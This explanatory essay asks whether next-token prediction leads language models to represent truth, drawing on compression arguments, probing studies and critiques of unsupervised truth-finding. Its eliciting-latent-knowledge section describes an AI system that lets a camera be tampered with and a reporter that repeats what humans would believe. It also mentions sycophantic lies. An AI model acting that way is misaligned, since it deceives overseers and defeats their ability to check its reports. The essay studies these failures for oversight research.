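# Why Predicting Text Might Make a Language Model Represent Truth: The Compression and Truthful-Persona Arguments

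## The finding to be explained and the two explanations

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It takes in a passage as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. After "The city of Paris is in", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "France". Nobody marks the sentences in the training text as true or false, and many of them are false. Yet researchers have repeatedly found patterns inside trained models that separate true statements from false ones.

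Two arguments might explain this. According to the compression argument, a text predictor represents truth because the facts are the most compact hidden variable that explains what many different authors write. According to the truthful-persona argument, it does so by grouping authors who tend to be right and inferring whether the current text comes from that group.

### What the training objective rewards

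Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For each token of the training text the cost is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token the author actually wrote, and the loss is the average of these costs. A probability of one half costs one bit, a probability of one quarter two bits. (The total cost is also a code length, the number of bits it takes to write the text down with the model's help, and the compression argument builds on that.)

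The formula has no term for truth. Suppose that 70 of every 100 web pages on broken mirrors say that breaking one brings seven years of bad luck, and 30 mention only broken glass. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of about 0.88 bits on the choice between them. A model that gives the broken glass answer a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of about 4.7 bits. Training therefore moves the second model away from the correct answer and towards the 70/30 split.

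The calculation assumes that nothing else on the page gives a clue, but usually something does. A latent variable is a quantity that the text doesn't state but that helps the model predict the text once the model has inferred it. For example, an author's variety of English is a latent variable, because a page that contains "colour" will probably contain "favour" too. The compression argument proposes that the latent variable is the facts, and the truthful-persona argument proposes that it is the kind of author.

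### Common falsehoods in the output

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, measured how often language models repeat people's misconceptions. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of such misconceptions, in 38 categories from health to conspiracy theories. They put the questions to GPT-3 and three other model families of the time and judged the answers by hand, counting "I don't know" as truthful. The best performer, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for the human participant.

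Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. The largest in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call an answer like the second an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement with a high probability on the training text. A larger model predicts that text better and so, they argue, reproduces more of its common errors.

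A rival explanation is that the questions exploit quirks of the largest GPT-3, since TruthfulQA kept 437 of them partly because that model got them wrong. To test this, TruthfulQA changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. On those versions, truthfulness rose with size in every family. On the original questions, truthfulness also fell with size in GPT-Neo/J, which was not used to select them. Imitation better explains most of the result, though the paper acknowledges that subtler weaknesses are hard to rule out. The scores are for models from 2021 and are no guide to current ones.

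### Truth directions in the activations

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property of the text. To train one for truth, they run the model on labelled statements ("The city of Paris is in France", true; "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", false) and record the activation vector h at the final full stop. They then fit a vector w so that σ(w·h), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, is high for true statements and low for false ones. The simplest way to get w is to subtract the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones. If w also works on statements it was not fitted to, it is a candidate truth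 direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues found such directions without labels, by searching for one that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on labelled statements, but it failed when Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into the statements. The classifier had apparently learned something that correlated with truth only in its training data.

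Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models using statements that are hard to dispute, about where cities are, what Spanish words mean, and which of two numbers is larger. They copied single activation vectors from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and measured how far the model's verdict moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Vectors over the end of the statement had a large effect, so they trained their probes there. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy.

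Negated statements help test whether such a probe only detects how probable the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, but the resulting sentence is false. Across the negated Spanish statements, truth and log-probability correlated at −0.89. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on likely and unlikely nonfactual text did worse than chance on data of this kind, so the truth probes must pick up something besides plausibility.

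Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They added it to the activations of false statements and scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model calls the false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. But a direction from the merely likely text scored 0.70, and they left the reason open.

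The trouble with "not" got an explanation from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*. They approximate the activation vector of a statement as

μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P reverses when the sentence contains "not". A probe that sees only affirmative sentences, where p is always +1, finds a mixture of t_G and t_P, and on negated sentences the t_P part of the mixture points the wrong way. Along t_G alone, both kinds of sentence separated with an AUROC of 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one: 0.5 is guessing, and 0 is perfectly backwards.)

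### How stable the directions are

Work from 2025 and 2026 complicates the finding, partly by showing that it depends on a model's capability. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations in eight Llama models. Transfer failed on all six topics in the weakest model and succeeded on all six in the strongest, although they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain statements also transferred to sentences joined by "and" or "or", to multiple-choice questions and to trivia. Probes reached 1.0 on the trained network but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights, so the pattern comes from pretraining and not from the probe itself.

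The results get worse when the model has to compute an answer instead of recalling one. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) made statements harder in steps. One harder item was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. Arithmetic with several operations showed the same pattern. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain city statements classified negated ones almost exactly backwards, and it recovered only in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the two directions Bürger and colleagues found reflect a temporary stage in the computation, observed at one layer. They tested models with at most 9 billion parameters, and their harder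 statements were also longer, which makes the comparison slightly less clear.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the successes with the failures. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes transferred well between definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general and specialised truth directions, and that training a probe on one domain recovers a mix of the two.

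Some of the failure comes from the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on the other domains reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Since both arguments are about learning to predict text, the base models are the fairer test.

Probes also have trouble with statements that are neither true nor false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) wrote sentences about invented places, drugs and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," which no model can have learned anything about. Common probes often confidently labelled these sentences true or false, even when they had an option to abstain. In the 16 models examined, the directions for "true" and "false" were also not opposites, which they would be if a single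 axis ran from false to true. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that unrelated sentences placed before a statement often shifted a probe's output for it.

The two explanations have to account for a family of directions, some shared across many kinds of statement and others specific to one kind. These directions are clearest for simple facts that a capable model can recall.

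### The two arguments

The compression argument starts from the fact that many authors write about the same world, so their text depends on the same facts. A model with lower loss can encode that text in fewer bits. The argument assumes that authors make different errors, so one record of the facts plus some allowance for error takes less space than a separate record of what each author asserts. A network with limited capacity that predicts well will therefore represent the facts as a separate variable. The assumption about errors matters because a falsehood that many authors share also takes little space to record.

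The truthful-persona argument starts with the fact that some authors are right more often than others, and that the more reliable ones share recognisable features, such as a sober style or a habit of citing evidence. A model will predict the rest of a text better if it infers from the text so far what sort of author is writing. Authors who are reliable on one topic tend to be reliable on others, so the inference applies across subjects. The model will therefore represent a truthful persona, which is a cluster of reliable authors, and its signal for "true" will indicate that a member of this cluster would write the statement.

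Both explanations require that representing truth helps a model predict later text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen in a one-layer toy model. When the model was trained on data in which true statements occur alongside other true ones, separating true from false lowered its loss.

### What a "truth" feature might track

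A direction that separates true from false statements could be tracking at least three things:

- the facts;
- majority belief, meaning what most of the training text asserts on a question, which may differ from what most people or most experts think;
- what a certain kind of author would say, for instance a careful medical writer.

The table shows how each would label four statements, assuming, for illustration, that most text repeats the old story about knuckles.

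| Statement | The facts | Majority belief | A careful medical writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | true | true |
| Paris is not in France. | false | false | false |
| Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. | false | true | false |
| An error that textbooks and popular writing share | false | true | true |

Researchers have mostly trained probes on statements like those in the top two rows. Fitting uses only activations and labels, so when the three candidates give identical labels, it returns the same w whichever candidate the experimenter had in mind. If the network has a separate direction for each candidate, w may be any one of them or a blend. Accuracy on held-out statements cannot distinguish the candidates if their labels coincide there as well. Transfer to new topics or to negation does not distinguish them either, because a "not" in an uncontroversial sentence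 flips all three labels at once.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot tell truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" because their data contain only simple, uncontroversial statements. They control for how likely the text is, but not for these alternatives. Bao and colleagues think their own probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted belief and fact.

A few results bear on this question without settling it. Ying and colleagues counted "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, and probes trained on facts about the world handled such sentences well. That fits a feature for what texts support better than one for how the world is, unless the sentence counts as a plain fact about a book. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that when experimenters implant false claims by further training a model on documents asserting them, those claims resemble genuine knowledge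 on standard truth probes. What a probe classifies as true therefore depends on what the model's training documents assert. In the other direction, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what a past era believed points almost at right angles to the truth probe. That is some evidence that models represent belief and truth separately, but the beliefs of a past era differ from the majority belief of the training text, and the paper itself allows that its truth probe may track coherence or likelihood.

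## The compression argument: one record of facts behind many authors

### Prediction loss as code length

To compress a text is to write it in fewer bits from which it can be recovered exactly. A language model can do this by arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s that *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) applies to modern networks. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on to the end of the text. If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the final interval is 1/16 wide, and it takes about four bits to name a number inside it. The decoder runs the same model and recovers each token by checking which part of the interval contains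 the number.

Four is also the sum of the three tokens' losses, 1 + 2 + 1. The code for any text is as long as its total cross-entropy loss, to within a bit or two, so cutting the loss by a thousand bits shortens the code by about a thousand bits. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) treats average code length and training loss as the same quantity.

The decoder can't work without the model, however, and the model takes bits to write down too. The minimum description length principle, a rule for choosing between models, therefore counts both parts:

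total length = L(model) + L(data given model)

L(model) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and L(data given model) is the code length of the data when the model supplies the probabilities. The best model has the smallest sum of the two. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) applies this sum to language models, whose architecture and weights make up L(model). Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, compresses text far better than gzip. But Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it saves more space than it takes up only when compressing a very large body of text.

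Ordinary training lowers only L(data given model). The loss contains no charge for the size of the model or for what its weights store.

### Twenty authors and one table

Suppose twenty authors each answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions. Half the true answers are "yes", and each author has a 10% chance of getting each question wrong, independently of the other authors and questions. If the coder treats every answer as a coin flip, it needs one bit per answer, or 20,000 bits in total.

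The coder could instead write down one table with a single answer to each question, for 1,000 bits, and then encode how each author departs from it. An answer that agrees with the table has a probability of 0.9 and costs −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits. An answer that departs from it has a probability of 0.1 and costs −log₂ 0.1 = 3.322 bits. On average an answer costs

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits

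and 20,000 answers cost 9,380 bits. With the table, the total is 10,380 bits, a little over half the cost of coding each answer separately.

| What the model stores | L(model) | L(data given model) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| One shared table | 1,000 | 9,380 | 10,380 |
| Every author's every answer | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

The coder isn't given the true answers, so the table has to come from the authors' answers. If k of the twenty authors say "yes" to a question, then entering "yes" in the table produces 20 − k departures, and entering "no" produces k. Each departure takes 3.17 bits more than an agreement, so the shorter code has "yes" in the table when k is more than 10 and "no" when k is less than 10. The table therefore records the answer that most authors give to each question, whether or not that answer is true.

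In this example the table is still almost certainly correct. An entry is wrong only if at least 11 of the 20 authors make the same mistake, which happens in about 7 of every 10 million questions. A ten-ten split, which leaves the entry undecided, is about nine times as likely. The majority is right because the authors err rarely and independently. If each author were wrong 40% of the time, the total would be about 20,400 bits with a table of the true answers and smaller without one.

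A text predictor ends up using about as many bits as it would if it first wrote out a table of the true answers. Suppose an ideal predictor reads the authors one after another. It needs one bit to encode the first author's answer to a question and 0.680 bits for the second author's, because two authors agree 82% of the time. The number falls towards 0.469 bits as the earlier answers make the true one clear. Over all twenty authors, the excess above 0.469 bits per answer adds up to almost exactly one bit per question, which is the length of one table entry.

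### Facts that constrain one another

The table stores each answer independently, but facts constrain one another. Suppose that 990 of the questions ask, for every pair among 45 cities, which city is further north. The table needs 990 bits to store the answers. But the true answers all follow from a single north-to-south ordering of the cities, and specifying that ordering takes only log₂ 45! ≈ 186 bits. Adding a forty-sixth city takes at most about 5.5 more bits, which determine the answers to 45 new questions.

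The ordering is also useful outside the quiz. A city's latitude helps predict the hours of daylight in a travel diary, the crops in a farming report and the month a character in a novel first sees snow, even though none of these authors mentions latitude. An author's random mistake about Oslo and Madrid doesn't help predict anything else. A predictor under pressure to compress should therefore store the facts that many texts depend on, in a form that lets it derive other facts from them.

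Unlike counting votes, compression penalises a popular answer that contradicts the ordering, because that answer must be stored as a separate exception, which takes extra bits. Whether this penalty is enough to favour the truth over a shared misconception depends on how many authors share the misconception and how much other text the true answer helps to predict.

### Sutskever's strong version

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, discussed compression in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA. He said that a network which compresses text really well learns a representation of the process that produced the text (transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He described text as "a projection of the world", a phrase also quoted in NVIDIA's report of the event, *AI Opener* (2023). He gave the example of a detective novel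 that breaks off just as the detective is about to name the criminal, where predicting the next word requires working out who did it.

Sutskever made an equally strong claim in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), where he said that a model can't predict well without understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token." At Stanford, in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), he said more modestly that understanding is hard to define but prediction error is easy to measure, so OpenAI optimises prediction to get understanding.

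He set out the theory behind these remarks in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, and *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* gives a machine transcript of it. A good compressor should need no more bits for two files together than for the two separately, and any saving comes from structure that the files share. If the twenty authors are split evenly between two files, each file takes 1,000 + 4,690 = 5,690 bits, or 11,380 for both. Compressed together, the files take 10,380 bits. This saves 1,000 bits because the table is stored once instead of twice.

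The ideal compressor in Sutskever's theory finds the shortest program that outputs the data. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. Sutskever proposed that training a large network by gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the loss) amounts to a search over programs, and that larger networks approximate the ideal better. He admitted that the theory still involves a lot of hand-waving, and said that one can explain how GPT models behave without mentioning compression, since they learn which text tends to follow which.

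Sutskever's claim covers all the causes of text, and facts are only one of them. In his conversation with Huang, he includes people's hopes, dreams and motivations among the things the network learns. He also says that a truthful assistant requires additional training after the prediction stage. His example of the detective novel works because the author has decided who did it, so predicting the next word and solving the case are the same task. When the author of a web page is wrong about broken mirrors, predicting the next word is no longer the same as finding the truth, and a model that represents the process behind the page has to represent the author's mistake.

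Sutskever's best evidence has a similar limit. Before the GPT models, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and a single neuron came to track whether the review was positive or negative. So prediction alone can produce a readable latent variable. But the truth of one claim may affect nothing else on the page, unlike a reviewer's mood, which affects nearly every sentence of the review. In a later interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". That fits poorly with his earlier claim, because one would expect a network that had recovered the reality behind its training text to generalise better.

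### Levinstein and Herrmann's modest version

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, make the much weaker claim that it should be "a very live hypothesis" that language models track truths about the world. They are replying to critics who hold that a system that only predicts words cannot be sensitive to truth. Emily Bender and colleagues called such systems "stochastic parrots", and Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare language model has no notion of truth or falsehood. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make one. In the same way, telling true from false might help a model predict the next token.

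They don't claim that prediction requires a model to represent truth. They cite evolutionary models in which accurate beliefs bring little or no advantage, and others in which selection works against having beliefs at all, and they conclude that the question is largely empirical. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares language models with humans, who track the truth in some domains even though evolution selected them for reproduction. The paper leaves open the possibility that language models don't represent truth.

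This version doesn't depend on code lengths, so it would still hold if the compression argument failed. But it doesn't predict which truths a model will represent, or whether the model will favor the truth when most authors are wrong. The compression argument does, so it needs stronger assumptions.

### The assumptions

A table of facts shortens the code in the example. To get from there to the claim that a trained network represents truth, the compression argument needs five assumptions:

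- authors' errors are diverse and independent;
- the same facts recur across many texts;
- the network has too little capacity for memorising to win;
- gradient descent finds short descriptions;
- the network stores the result in a form that a probe can read.

The table is true because the authors' errors are independent, but the code can be short even when they aren't. If all twenty authors copied their answers from one newspaper that is wrong 10% of the time, the table would take 1,000 bits and the departures would take none. That code is a tenth as long as the original one, and about 100 of its entries are wrong. If the authors instead form four groups of five, and each group copies from its own independent source that is wrong 10% of the time, about 4 of the 1,000 entries will be wrong and another 49 will be ties. Authors on the internet often copy from one another, and the misconceptions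 that Lin and colleagues collected are by definition errors that many people share. Independence is a reasonable assumption for slips of memory and typing mistakes, but it fails for popular beliefs.

Recording a fact helps compression only if the record saves more bits than it takes to store. With authors who err 10% of the time, a one-bit entry saves 0.531 bits each time an author answers the question, so the savings exceed the entry's size from the second author on. They never do for a fact that appears in only one text, unless the model can derive it from other facts. Kelly generalizes this point in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*, arguing that compression preserves what recurs across texts, so a model learns what citations look like but loses the link between a particular citation and what the cited work found. His argument is conceptual and has no experiments behind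 it, but it fits the earlier finding that truth directions are clearest for simple facts that a model can recall. The compression argument therefore gives little reason to expect a truth signal for obscure claims.

The assumption about capacity comes up in informal discussions of compression, such as the online essay *The Slogan Strikes Again*. The assumption is that a large enough model could memorise its training text and reach a perfect loss, but that today's models are too small and have to learn structure instead. This is surely right for the training text as a whole. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 128 billion bits, or about an eighth of a bit per token if it trains on a trillion tokens.

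But that doesn't determine what a network stores on any particular topic. Counting both parts of the code, storing every author's answers takes 20,000 bits and using the table takes 10,380. Training, however, minimises only L(data given model), which is zero for storing everything and 9,380 bits for the table. Only limited room in the weights discourages storing everything, and 20,000 bits is a tiny fraction of the 128 billion that a model can hold. On topics that people write about a great deal, a network has room to store the right answer, the wrong ones, and which sorts of author give each. Those topics include the famous misconceptions, so the pressure to compress is weakest where truth and majority belief are most likely to differ.

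### Does training compress?

The assumption that gradient descent finds short descriptions has the most direct recent test. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured how much information a network's activations hold at different points in training. They write X for the text so far, Y for the text that follows and Z for the activations. I(X;Z) is the mutual information between X and Z, meaning how much the activations reveal about the text so far, and I(Y;Z) is how much they reveal about what comes next. Under the information bottleneck, a theory of optimal lossy compression, the best activations minimise

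I(X;Z) − β·I(Y;Z)

where β sets how much the theory values prediction over brevity. Activations that keep only what helps with prediction have a ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) close to 1.

Conklin and colleagues followed OLMo2 7B, an open model, through its training and estimated these quantities on 10,000 samples from a broad web crawl. The activations first gained information about the text that follows. As the loss levelled off, they then lost information about the input and slowly approached the optimal ratio. Across six families of open models, those closer to the optimum also scored better on six benchmarks.

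This supports the idea that training behaves like compression, with several reservations. The text before and after a token is too varied to measure directly, so Conklin and colleagues used short runs of tokens instead, in most of their results a single token. They acknowledge that earlier work on small networks found that such a compression phase can depend on the type of nonlinearity, and that networks can generalise without one. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters also struggled to compress late in training, though one might expect the smallest models to compress most if limited capacity forced networks to compress.

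The argument's two-part code also counts the bits in the weights, whereas Conklin and colleagues measured information in the activations. A network's activations could carry very little information while its weights store a lot of memorised text. The ratio doesn't identify which information the activations keep. Facts, popular errors and an author's style all help to predict the next token, so activations that keep any of them can be close to optimal.

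### From a table of facts to a truth signal

The last assumption is that the network stores the facts in a readable form. Sutskever conceded in the Simons talk that his theory gives no reason why representations should be linear, meaning that a simple probe can read them off as a direction. He has seen this happen constantly and thinks the reason must be deep, but he doesn't know what it is. A network could hold 1,000 correct answers in 1,000 unrelated places in its weights and still have a short code. Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for a belief-like representation are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across different subjects. Compression favours a uniform representation only if the network saves bits by reusing it.

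A further difficulty is that the table answers questions such as where Paris is, while a truth probe reads whether the statement the model has just processed is correct. To have that signal, the network must compare the statement with its table and keep the result. In the example of the twenty authors, keeping the result does not improve prediction. Every author errs 10% of the time and errors are independent, so after an author answers question 5 wrongly, the model should still assign a probability of 0.9 to the right answer to question 6. The shortest code therefore needs the table but not a record of which statements were false. Such a record becomes useful only if errors cluster, so that one false statement makes others on the same page more likely.

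## Truth or common opinion as the shorter description

The table in the twenty-author example is true only because the authors err rarely and independently. The main objection to the compression argument concerns questions that most authors get wrong. To predict what people write, a model needs a record of what they say, which may take less space than a record of the facts.

### Fifty shared misconceptions

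Suppose that on 50 of the 1,000 questions, 90% of the answers repeat the same misconception, while on the other 950, 90% are right, as before. The answers agree with one another exactly as much as in the original example, so the total with a table of majority answers is still 10,380 bits, although 50 entries in the table are now false.

A table of the true answers does equally well on the 950 ordinary questions. But on the 50 misconceptions, nine answers in ten differ from the table, and each of those takes 3.32 bits to encode. The average answer there takes 3.0 bits, three times as many as a coin flip, and the overall total comes to about 12,900 bits. If the code assumes a 14% error rate instead of 10%, which suits this table better, the total only falls to about 12,700.

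The coder can repair the table of truths by adding a list of the questions on which most people are wrong. One question in twenty belongs on the list. Marking such a question costs −log₂ 0.05 = 4.32 bits and passing over any other question costs 0.074 bits, so the whole list costs

50 × 4.32 + 950 × 0.074 ≈ 286 bits.

With the list, the coder knows the popular answer to every question, and the total is about 10,670 bits.

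| What the model stores | L(model) | L(data given model) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers | 1,000 | 9,380 | 10,380 |
| True answers | 1,000 | 11,916 | 12,916 |
| True answers and the list of exceptions | 1,286 | 9,380 | 10,666 |

Recording the truth therefore takes 286 bits more than recording opinion, or nearly 6 bits per misconceived fact. Pressure to compress favours storing these truths only if their consequences in other text save at least that many bits. Suppose other texts contain yes/no details that match the true answer 90% of the time. Knowing the true answer then saves 0.531 bits on each detail, just as a table entry did on each author's answer, so a fact must help predict eleven details to save more bits than it takes to store. A fact about geography or physics easily has that many consequences, but a fact about the origin of a proverb may have none.

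Code length doesn't determine which table a network stores and which it derives, though. Each question has only two possible answers, so flipping the 50 listed entries turns either table into the other. A network could store the popular answers and the list in the same 10,666 bits and still compute every true answer. Truth might then have no direction of its own in the activations, even though the network has the information.

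The tie breaks if different communities have different misconceptions. Imagine five communities, each wrong about 50 questions that the other four get right. A coder can record what all five believe by storing the true answers once and adding a list of each community's errors, for 1,000 + 5 × 286 = 2,430 bits. If it starts from the first community's beliefs instead, each of the other four differs on 100 questions, and the total is 1,000 + 4 × 469, or about 2,880 bits. Starting from the true answers is shorter because most communities believe each one. But that also makes the majority across the five communities right about every question. This result again depends on independent errors, now between communities instead of authors, so it doesn't apply to a misconception that all five share.

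### Whether predicting people requires the facts

One reply to the objection is that a record of opinions isn't enough to predict what people write, because their writing also depends on the world around them. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues compare a language model's training data to the output of a camera. The data depends on the world, on how the world shapes what people put on the internet, and on how that text was collected and filtered. They find it implausible that larger models simulate only the author of a text, since human behaviour isn't well defined without an environment to respond to.

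In a story, Maria leaves her keys in a bowl by the door and goes to bed. During the night her brother borrows the keys and forgets them in his coat. In the morning Maria walks over to the bowl. To predict that sentence, a model needs to represent where Maria believes the keys are. The next sentence probably reports that the bowl is empty, and to predict that, the model also needs to represent where the keys really are.

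Maria's belief also takes little extra information to represent once the model has the facts. It follows from where she last saw the keys, so the model can compute her error from what happened and what she missed. The model needs the facts to work out what each person got wrong and when they will discover it.

The reply is strongest for facts with many observable effects. People who believe that the earth is flat still write about time zones and long flights, which fit a round earth. But hardly any text outside medical research would read differently if cracking your knuckles did cause arthritis. Most people who repeat that claim heard it from someone else, so a model can predict the error without representing the truth. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect a model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant parts of the world, because extra detail improves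 prediction less and less.

Maria's keys are wherever the narrator puts them, just as the culprit in Sutskever's detective novel is whoever the author chose. Stories like Maria's therefore push a model to separate what a character believes from what the text treats as real, which is a weaker requirement than separating what people believe from what is real.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

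Even if a network represents the facts, a researcher who looks for them may find a model of human opinion instead. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary high-security building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building and chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks normal. To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's internal state.

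People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would fit those answers:

- A direct translator maps the system's internal variables onto human concepts and reports where the diamond is.
- A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

They give different answers only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when the owner of the diamond needs the reporter. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them.

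Christiano and colleagues raise the compression argument's question in another setting when they ask whether a penalty on complexity would favour the direct translator. The direct translator looks simpler because it only has to define the concepts in the questions, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But those definitions may grow as the system's picture of the world becomes more detailed, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the system represents the room as atoms or fields, for example, the definition of the number of people in it may be very long. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject the penalty because one such scenario is plausible, without claiming that it is likely.

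*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) applies the problem to language models, with a probe as the reporter. A linear probe is far too small to contain a model of human reasoning, but a language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may already compute what a person would say about a statement. The probe could then act as a human simulator just by finding that signal. If the facts and human opinion each have a direction in the activations, a preference for simple probes gives no reason to expect the probe to find the facts.

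### The search for truth without labels

Human labels favour the human simulator wherever people are wrong, so one remedy is to use no labels at all. The consistency method of Burns and colleagues, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works this way. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both. It rescales the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately, so that the final word itself doesn't stand out. Then it looks for a probe p that minimises

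[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term penalises a probe that hedges. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, and outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, Burns and colleagues found that CCS beat asking the model directly by 4% on average.

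Burns recognised that a model that predicts human text probably also represents what a human would say, and that his method might find that instead of the model's own view. But he expected a model to have only a few of these truth-like features, since it would rarely help to compute what one particular celebrity thinks of a statement. A researcher could list the candidates and use a little extra information to choose among them. On questions that no human can answer, a feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while the model's own view might be confident.

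This test works where people don't know the answer, but not where they hold misconceptions, because they are confident about those. On the 50 questions in the example, both features would give confident answers, and the test wouldn't show which one was right. Burns guessed that the truth-like features in the models of 2022 corresponded very roughly to what a human would call true, and to nothing beyond that.

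Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, disputed both the method and the claim that truth-like features are few. They proved that any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, satisfies the consistency condition as well as truth does. A probe could output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to one and each is 0 or 1, so the loss is zero. The proof doesn't establish that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

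In one experiment, "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, which CCS was supposed to sort into positive and negative. In Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the CCS probes separated the two words perfectly instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for texts about companies and the right answer for other texts. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

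The experiments with Alice are weaker evidence about beliefs than they look. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that when the prompt states her opinion, the probe may only be detecting whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice. The version about companies avoids this problem, but in that version the other unsupervised methods mostly kept giving the right answers. The evidence that CCS follows prominent features is stronger, because its answers agreed closely with those of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most and ignores consistency. The consistency condition therefore seems to contribute little.

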